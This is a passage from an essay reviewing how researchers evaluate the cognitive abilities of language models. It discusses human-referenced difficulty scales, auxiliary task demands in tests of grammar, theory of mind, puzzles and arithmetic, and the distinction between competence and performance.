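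The method was checked by having the model predict results for a full sample from those of a subgroup, and the reported errors were low for the best versions. This is a reasonable check, but it covers only people who took the tests, so it cannot confirm estimates for people who did not, such as a sixty-year-old farmer who left school at ten.

With the scales aligned this way, Romero and colleagues find that current models compare better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. A single "human-level" score would hide this difference, as would a comparison with whichever students were easiest to recruit. Romero and colleagues think a scale can be useful without being natural, and mention the metre and horsepower as units that people agreed on.

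The proposal still depends on whether human difficulty is a decent guide to machine difficulty. Romero and colleagues argue that it is. They cite tests on addition and anagrams, in which models' performance was related to measures of difficulty, and METR's finding that models succeed less often on longer tasks.

Humanity's First Exam shows that questions that are easy for people can be hard for models. On Romero and colleagues' scale, a question that 90.8% of people answer correctly is at level 0.04 if the base is 10, very close to the bottom. Models that can answer questions far up the knowledge scales sometimes fail questions this easy. DeepMind looked for such cases, so they don't show that the correlation is weak overall. But Romero and colleagues left out every question that needs a picture, and pictures caused most of the failures DeepMind found. The scales may therefore work best where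 the same questions are hard for people and models.

### The case for "strange intelligence"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to expect AI and humans to find the same things hard. They build on Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI will advance along a single path from narrow skills through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and "strange" if it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share. They expect AI to be strange even within one field, where the same system may produce a brilliant insight and an error that hardly any human expert would make.

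One argument against using the human level as a standard is that it shifts. Chess, for example, stopped counting as a peak of intellect once machines had mastered it. The standard is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths against another, and it favours tasks that suit our species. People learn languages easily but have small working memories and do arithmetic slowly. Another intelligent being might write a standard that gives those weaknesses more weight.

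The second argument starts from Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, so whether a model or a person ranks higher can depend on the weights chosen. Suppose a model scores 90 on proofs and 60 on reading pictures, while a person scores 40 and 95. With equal weights, the model wins by 75 to 67.5. If pictures count double, the person wins by about 77 to 70.

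If they are right, we should expect even the most capable systems to fail some tasks that look easy. Miscounting a row of mugs would not, on its own, refute the claim that a model has outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a model's high score on an IQ test or a bar exam would not show that its abilities are broad.

The words "on its own" matter because without them the argument could excuse any number of failures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define generality as success across a range of tasks, so each kind of task that a system cannot do reliably makes it a little less general. A single wrong answer about a picture barely reduces a system's generality, but repeated errors about position and direction reduce it more, because so many practical goals depend on getting these right.

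If no fair weighting exists, calling a model outstandingly intelligent also depends on a choice of weights, which makes the praise harder to justify. Some comparisons still hold, because a system that does better at nearly everything will come out ahead under almost any weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this when they say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The models in DeepMind's test are harder to compare with people, since they are far ahead of most people in some respects and behind in others.

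### Reliability on easy tasks

A user deciding whether to give a model a job may not care what a failure implies about intelligence. If the model misreads a delivery form, the parcel goes to the wrong address whether the cause was poor vision, an odd layout or a lack of understanding. Kelly and colleagues argue that companies can automate urgent or critical work only if they are confident that the model will do it every time. They define reliability as consistently correct output and do not present their scores as a measure of intelligence.

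This is compatible with what Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, because a system can be highly intelligent but unfit for a particular job. It also justifies considering human difficulty in a test. People tend to check work they think is hard and accept work that looks trivial without checking it, so an error on an easy task is more likely to reach the customer. Requiring failures to be surprising therefore helps to find the mistakes that human supervisors are least likely to look for.

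The exam is a limited guide for users, though, because its designers did not choose questions by how often they come up at work or how much harm a mistake would do. Some of what it tests, such as identifying which mugs are steaming, is rarely needed in business. Astra's score of 92.4% is therefore not an estimate of how reliably it would handle invoices.

The models also could not search the web or run code, because Kelly and colleagues wanted the results to reflect the model itself. That suits a study of the model, but a company would use the model with software that might enlarge part of an image or count the objects separately. The company needs to test that whole system on its own documents, several times each.

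The cause of a failure matters again when the user wants to prevent the next one. Sharper scans may solve the problem if a model misreads small print, but they will do little if it loses track of which box an arrow points to. In that case, someone may have to check every diagram.

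## What the cases share and the remedies proposed

In each of the eight cases, researchers relied on an assumption that holds better for people than for machines. The table shows what they changed to test it.

| Case | Assumption taken from people | Effect on the verdict | What researchers changed | Did the verdict move? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | Anyone who knows the grammar can answer questions about it | Too low for small models | Compared probabilities | Yes for pairs, much less for single sentences |
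| Faux pas stories | Readers will guess what a character knew | Too low for GPT-4, too high for LLaMA2-70B | Asked which explanation was likelier, varied the endings | Yes, for both |
| Letter strings | A new alphabet adds little work | Disputed | Let the model run code | Yes for the model with code, unclear for the model alone |
| Coloured grids | Digits convey the same puzzle as a picture | Often too high with digits, too low with images | Asked for the rule as well as the grid | Yes, in both directions |
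| Tower of Hanoi | Anyone who can reason about the puzzle can list every move | Too low, if the claim is about planning | Asked for a program or for one move at a time | Yes for knowing the method, no for long lists in one answer |
| Addition | Real adding follows the schoolbook method | Too low for general but unfamiliar methods | Looked inside the network | Yes for small networks, open for language models |
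| Prompts | A reader knows what the examiner wants | Too low for base models | Changed the layout, role or tone | Yes for GPT-3's translations, hardly for politeness or pay |
| Human difficulty | Machines find the same things hard | Too high from exams, unclear from easy questions | Changed the comparison group, repeated the questions | Yes for GPT-4's bar exam rank |

The bias lowered some scores and raised others, so evaluators cannot correct it just by judging models more generously. Excusing only the low scores on the faux pas questions would have left LLaMA2-70B wrongly ranked first.

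### How the cases differ

Some of the distortions fade as models improve. Questions about grammar seriously hindered small models, but in the largest Gemma 4 models they worked better than probabilities. This kind of obstacle exaggerates progress. Suppose a small model scores 80% when researchers read its probabilities and 55% when they ask it questions, while a large model scores 85% and 83%. The large model then appears 28 points better when tested with questions, but only 5 points better when tested with probabilities.

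Stronger models also face new obstacles because researchers give them longer tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could reuse its earlier reasoning. A model could not have this problem in a test that asks one short question at a time, because it would have no earlier reasoning to reuse.

A change that removes an obstacle may also remove part of the test. A model that must choose between two answers can guess right half the time. It can also write the standard Tower of Hanoi program from memory, or answer "didn't know" to every faux pas story. A higher score is weak evidence of ability until researchers have ruled out these shortcuts.

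In other cases, the two sides could agree on every number and still disagree about the model. Whether a faulty list of a thousand moves counts against a model's reasoning depends on whether carrying out a plan is part of reasoning. Grammar is open to the same kind of dispute. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) reject the common assumption that generalising in language requires symbolic rules. They hold that speakers combine flexible constructions that depend on context, and want tests to take account of factors such as frequency. If they are right, a benchmark that treats every effect of frequency as an error sets a standard that people don't meet either.

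### The published remedies

Most of the proposed remedies come from psychology. Mitchell set out six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and discussed them again in a Quanta Magazine podcast interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Here is what each principle would mean in one of the cases.

| Principle | Application |
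| --- | --- |
| Be aware of your own anthropomorphic biases | Do not assume that a model with a good bar exam score has a lawyer's other skills |
| Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and design controls | Include stories in which nobody commits a faux pas |
| Vary the items to test robustness and generalisation | Repeat the letter strings in a scrambled alphabet |
| Be curious about mechanisms | Ask for the rule behind each coloured grid |
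| Consider performance and competence separately | Read sentence probabilities as well as asking about grammar |
| Analyse failures and embrace negative results | Find the first bad move in each Tower of Hanoi answer |

Only the fifth principle is directly about abilities that a test may hide. Mitchell illustrates it with babies under about nine months old, who do not look for a toy that someone has covered with a cloth. Jean Piaget concluded that they did not know the toy still existed. Later researchers suggested that the babies forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements.

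Analysing failures can also reveal a hidden ability. Mitchell cites *Embers of Autoregression*, which found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. Researchers could check for this effect in the letter-string problems, where right answers in a scrambled alphabet, such as t n j q, are unlikely strings. If the wrong answers look more like ordinary text, some of the errors may come from writing the answer rather than finding it.

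*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond the score. Transcripts from tests that models had nearly mastered still contained signs of how capable each model was. In some domains, these signs appeared in the model's reasoning and tool use but not in the messages it wrote.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take five principles from the study of animals. They advise researchers to design controls with an adversarial attitude, vary the stimuli, study the kinds of failure, separate behaviour from mechanism, and "meet the organism where it is". Their review draft, also called *Position*, gives some good examples of tasks that misled their designers. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees had to pick the picture that matched one they had just seen, and got more than 90% right. Further controls showed that they had learned 17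 separate rules about what to choose, rather than how to match pictures. Pigeons on a similar task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures and switched to a general rule when there were up to 768.

When behaviour looks right but nobody knows what produces it, Rane and colleagues recommend the label "functional". Adult meerkats, for example, bring injured prey to their pups and do so less often as the pups grow. Biologists can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults know what the pups have learned. Researchers could likewise credit GPT-4 with functional theory of mind for its answers to the reworded faux pas questions. The label could cause confusion because Riemer and colleagues use "functional theory of mind" to mean adapting one's behaviour to others, which GPT-4 failed to do in the turn-taking game.

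Rane and colleagues also tried their principles on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They tested transitive inference, such as concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o scored 97% when the prompt ranked animals by their real size, 92% when it used random strings, and 78% when it ranked the animals in the wrong order. A fourth version, which came from animal research, did not mention size. The model saw two neighbouring words from a hidden order of seven, chose one, and was told whether it was correct. After 60 trials, it had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as the second and the sixth. It scored 40%, roughly what guessing would give.

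They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference, but another check follows from their own fifth principle. "Correct" and "incorrect" do not imply an order the way "bigger" does, so the model may have treated the pairs as unrelated facts. Researchers could tell it that the words form a ranking. If it then succeeded, its problem would have been noticing the order, not reasoning about it. Pigeons and monkeys manage such tasks without any explanation, so needing one would still be a weakness.

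Lance Ying and colleagues write in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that Anna Ivanova's guidelines, *How to evaluate the cognitive abilities of LLMs* (2025), emphasise construct validity and controlled experiments. The bar exam's main weakness as a test of legal skill is its construct validity. Better controls would help with Banwait's grid game, where some versions changed more than the format.

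Ying and colleagues focus on benchmarks for humanlike intelligence. They want researchers to measure models against real people, compare the full range of answers rather than just the most common one, and record how strongly each person leans towards an answer. They also recommend basing tasks on a theory of the ability and making them more like real situations. They cite a review that found 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind, whereas many AI benchmarks use only the false-belief test.

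Researchers collected 2,685 responses from 117 people on samples from nine benchmarks to see how well the existing answer keys match human judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, the answer key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

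This advice would change what counts as a good score on the faux pas test. Some people did not give the official answer to the apple pie story, so a model that always gives it is more "correct" than people but less like them. Ying and colleagues also distinguish ambiguous situations from questions that people read in different ways. The pie story is ambiguous, and a humanlike model should reproduce people's disagreement about it because that disagreement is part of human social judgement. Disagreement over the test's opening question, which some people took to be about blame, instead reflects a flaw in the test.

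### If every failure has an excuse

One objection is that if evaluators can blame any failure on an auxiliary factor, no test can show that a model lacks an ability.

Suppose a model is asked whether ungrammatical sentences are acceptable and says yes. Someone defending the claim that the model knows grammar blames the question, so researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to sentences instead. When the model fails again, the defender blames the formatting, then the lack of examples, then the limit on written reasoning. Each excuse is plausible because each has been right about some model on some test. But a defender who can always find another excuse never has to give up the claim that the model knows grammar.

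The difficulty is partly logical, because researchers cannot try every condition, and a model that has failed under all those tried might still succeed under another. Millière and Rathkopf define competence in terms of ideal conditions, so their definition has the same loophole. They treat failures as evidence, but only as "defeasible" evidence, which later findings can overturn.

Sceptics can likewise explain away any success as the result of memorised answers, a shortcut or a clue in the prompt, and outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data to check. The objection is therefore a reason for both sides to say in advance what would change their minds, not a reason to return to the old habit of questioning successes and accepting failures.

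An excuse for a model's failure is worth taking seriously if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Anyone who offers such an excuse should therefore name the obstacle before the next experiment, as Pasternak did before trying more unusual formatting.

Researchers need to vary the obstacle while keeping everything else the same, as Webb and colleagues did when they added controls to separate the effect of running code from the effect of written reasoning.

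A good excuse for a model's failure also predicts which items the model will do better on and which it will not. If GPT-5 has trouble with addition because its software groups digits in threes, it should do better on numbers with three, six or nine digits, and Bie and colleagues found that it does. The counting explanation for letter strings is weaker by this test because it does not apply to the digit grids with a moved blank.

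The easier test must still be hard to pass without the ability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It would occasionally produce a perfect answer to any prompt. A test that UNIFORM passes half the time, such as a choice between two sentences, needs many items before a good score is strong evidence of the ability.

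Tests also need controls for less obvious shortcuts. McCoy and Zhou (2025), in *How to evaluate large language models*, suggest minimal pairs for abilities beyond grammar and recommend several conditions to control for confounds. In one example, a model should prefer a valid argument (Socrates is a man and all men are mortal, so he is mortal) to an invalid one (Socrates is mortal, so he is a man). A model could pass because the valid argument is famous, so a researcher should add pairs with invented names and unfamiliar properties.

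Finally, researchers can look for the mechanism behind a failure, which Millière and Rathkopf call the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused it. In their view, an obstacle is a real extra demand if the failure comes from parts of the system that do not contribute to its normal successes. The memorised answers in Nanda and colleagues' network fit this description well. Nobody has yet traced the letter-string failures this way.

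Researchers could test the counting explanation without looking inside the model by varying the alphabet and the size of the step separately and seeing which of two patterns the scores follow.

| Puzzle | If counting is the obstacle | If the unfamiliar order is the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal alphabet, steps of one | High | High |
| Normal alphabet, steps of four | Low | High |
| Scrambled alphabet, steps of one | High | Low |
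| Scrambled alphabet, steps of four | Low | Low |

The middle two rows can be used to test the explanations against each other. Older GPT models did badly on one-step puzzles in scrambled alphabets, which supports the explanation that the unfamiliar order is the obstacle. A defender of the counting explanation could reply that finding the next letter also involves counting, but would have to say so before seeing the results, and explain why GPT-4 could name neighbouring letters almost perfectly. If both obstacles are real, scores should be lowest in the last row. People should also be tested on the same four sets of puzzles, in case they find the longer steps hard too.

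Some failures are hard to explain away. Firestone found no excuse that fitted the image networks' failure to judge whether two shapes were the same. Another example is the failure of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on false-belief stories in which a move is announced, because people did well on them.

A negative verdict also requires enough failures. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause may be unstable output, ambiguous wording or software that misread the answer. It proposes grouping items that share the same conditions and looking for consistent failure within a group. Even then, the verdict has a margin of error. If a model fails all 25 attempts at one of Apple's puzzles at a given size, we can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 11%. That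 is a sound negative finding, provided it is reported as applying only to those conditions.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that allows evaluators to conclude that a model lacks a capability. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which does not imply that the model has intentions.

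More exactly, a model can do a task if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. Background conditions include the prompt and the procedure for picking tokens. If B stands for those conditions and r for the required reliability, we can write the definition as

P(success | trying, B) ≥ r for at least one B

A researcher can test whether a model is attempting a task by making one change to the input that should alter the answer and another that should not. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt began with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be right, but it would not count as addition because it would not change with the numbers. LLaMA2-70B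 failed part of this test on the faux pas stories, because its answers about what the speaker knew did not change significantly when researchers replaced a neutral ending with one that implied the speaker knew.

To apply the definition, an evaluator asks many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the answers given when the model was not trying. The model has the capability if it is reliable on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, and otherwise lacks it.

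This helps to explain why different prompts work. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples get a model to try the intended task, which is close to what Reynolds and McDonell call task location. Written reasoning makes success more likely when the model does try. A fair comparison between two models may therefore need a different prompt for each, since the same conditions may hold one back more than the other.

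The definition still leaves some ways to excuse a failure. An evaluator who discards answers may have very few left. If a model tries only four times and succeeds each time, its score is 100%, but its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 47%. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from such a narrow range of questions.

For some abilities, incompetence looks the same as not trying. A model that cannot distinguish good grammar from bad will tend to give the same answer to both. It therefore fails Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test for trying, and the evaluator discards the answers that might have shown that it lacks the ability. In Dentella and colleagues' experiment, text-davinci-003 said yes to nearly everything. By this test it was hardly trying, and we cannot tell from its answers alone whether it could have done better. Addition avoids this problem because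 a model can respond to every change in the numbers and still get the sums wrong. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test is not always adequate and that researchers may need to look inside the model.

They also leave open how many sets of conditions an evaluator must try and how reliably the model must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a problem within a fixed computing budget. Below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, the problem is practically impossible for the model. Above the higher one, the model can solve it reliably. Between the two, the model solves the problem on some attempts and not others, so neither "can" nor "cannot" describes its ability well. The thresholds make the claim precise, but someone still has to set the higher one. Harding and Sharadin note that even one success may be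 a concern if the ability is harmful.

Where the model ends is also partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and count most of the software around it as background conditions, but they add that sufficiently complex software makes a new model. Meyerson and colleagues' million-move system, which uses voting and keeps a record of the position, is probably a new model by this definition. It is unclear whether GPT-4 with a code tool is one too, and so whether the letter-string score it gets with the tool belongs to GPT-4.

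### Aeroplanes and birds

Some linguists would reject the search for hidden competence altogether. Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, argue that traditional linguistic tests were made to study competence in people, whereas models acquire language by other mechanisms and have no competence in the human sense. Similarly, we cannot infer that an aeroplane works like a bird because both fly. They accept tests that measure a model's performance but object to using tests of human competence to draw conclusions about a model's competence.

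When an English speaker rejects "Every child have studied", we can safely assume that they know how agreement works in thousands of other sentences, because people apply the same rule across sentences. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models*, warn of "unlicensed generalizations", in which researchers assume that a task reveals the same underlying abilities in a model as in a person. A good score on minimal pairs does not show that a model learned grammar as children do, or that its grammar is organised like ours.

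The best answer is that competence need not mean human competence. Millière and Rathkopf define it without reference to how a system acquired its capacity. The aeroplane supports this use of the word. Engineers know that it does not fly like a bird, but they still distinguish what it can do from what it does on a given day, since an aeroplane grounded by fog has not lost the capacity to fly.

Reporting only performance also leaves open which score to rely on when tests give different results. Hu and Frank's small models did well on one test of grammar and badly on another. An evaluator can record both scores, but without some view of what the models have learned, it is difficult to tell which score better predicts how they will handle grammatical agreement in an essay.

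That view needs support from models, not just from the test's record with people. Harding and Sharadin list some of the usual checks on a test: its results should be similar to those of other tests of the same ability and different from those of tests of other abilities. Li and Kim's direction inside the network is a start, since it separates new sentences by grammar and does not simply track probability. If several such methods agreed across many constructions, we could reasonably say that a model is competent in that part of grammar. If they disagreed, it would be better to follow Callegari and Simonsen's caution.

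### When a human standard is the right one

Some claims are about people as well as machines. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from humanlike performance, which means showing similar errors, doubts and disagreements. A network that adds perfectly by rotating points on circles is at least at human level but is not humanlike. The difference would not matter to an accountant, but it would matter to a psychologist using the network to study why children forget to carry, or to a researcher using models in place of survey participants.

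People also set the standard where their judgement decides what is right. Whether a joke is funny or a remark is tactless depends entirely on how people take it, so a model that departs from the whole range of human opinion has made a mistake. But Ying and colleagues point out that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive when the task is to prove a theorem.

Jobs can require human standards too, even when it doesn't matter whether the machine thinks like a person. An AI tutor that adds by estimates and last-digit rules still has to explain carrying, because the child has to learn it. A warehouse system has to count the boxes in a photograph, even if a picture is an unfair test of counting. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) makes a similar point about judging how well artificial systems, such as medical image networks and swarms of firefighting drones, register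 and use information. It suggests replacing the question of whether a system resembles people with "What needs to be there for the system to do x?"

AI systems that work alongside people may need to be predictable, among other things. Ying and colleagues argue that people can anticipate a machine's actions more easily if it reasons in familiar ways. Someone who knows that a model is removing the top object from each grid can guess what it will do when the colours change. If the model is actually removing the smallest digit, that person will guess wrong. This is a good reason to prefer the familiar rule in a shared task, though following the other rule is just as much an ability.

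Anyone who calls a model humanlike also has to test people. Leivada and colleagues use the term "human-like paradox" for attributing humanlike abilities to models without any human comparison. Claims that a model falls short of people also need this comparison, but neither Apple's study nor PotARCin included one.
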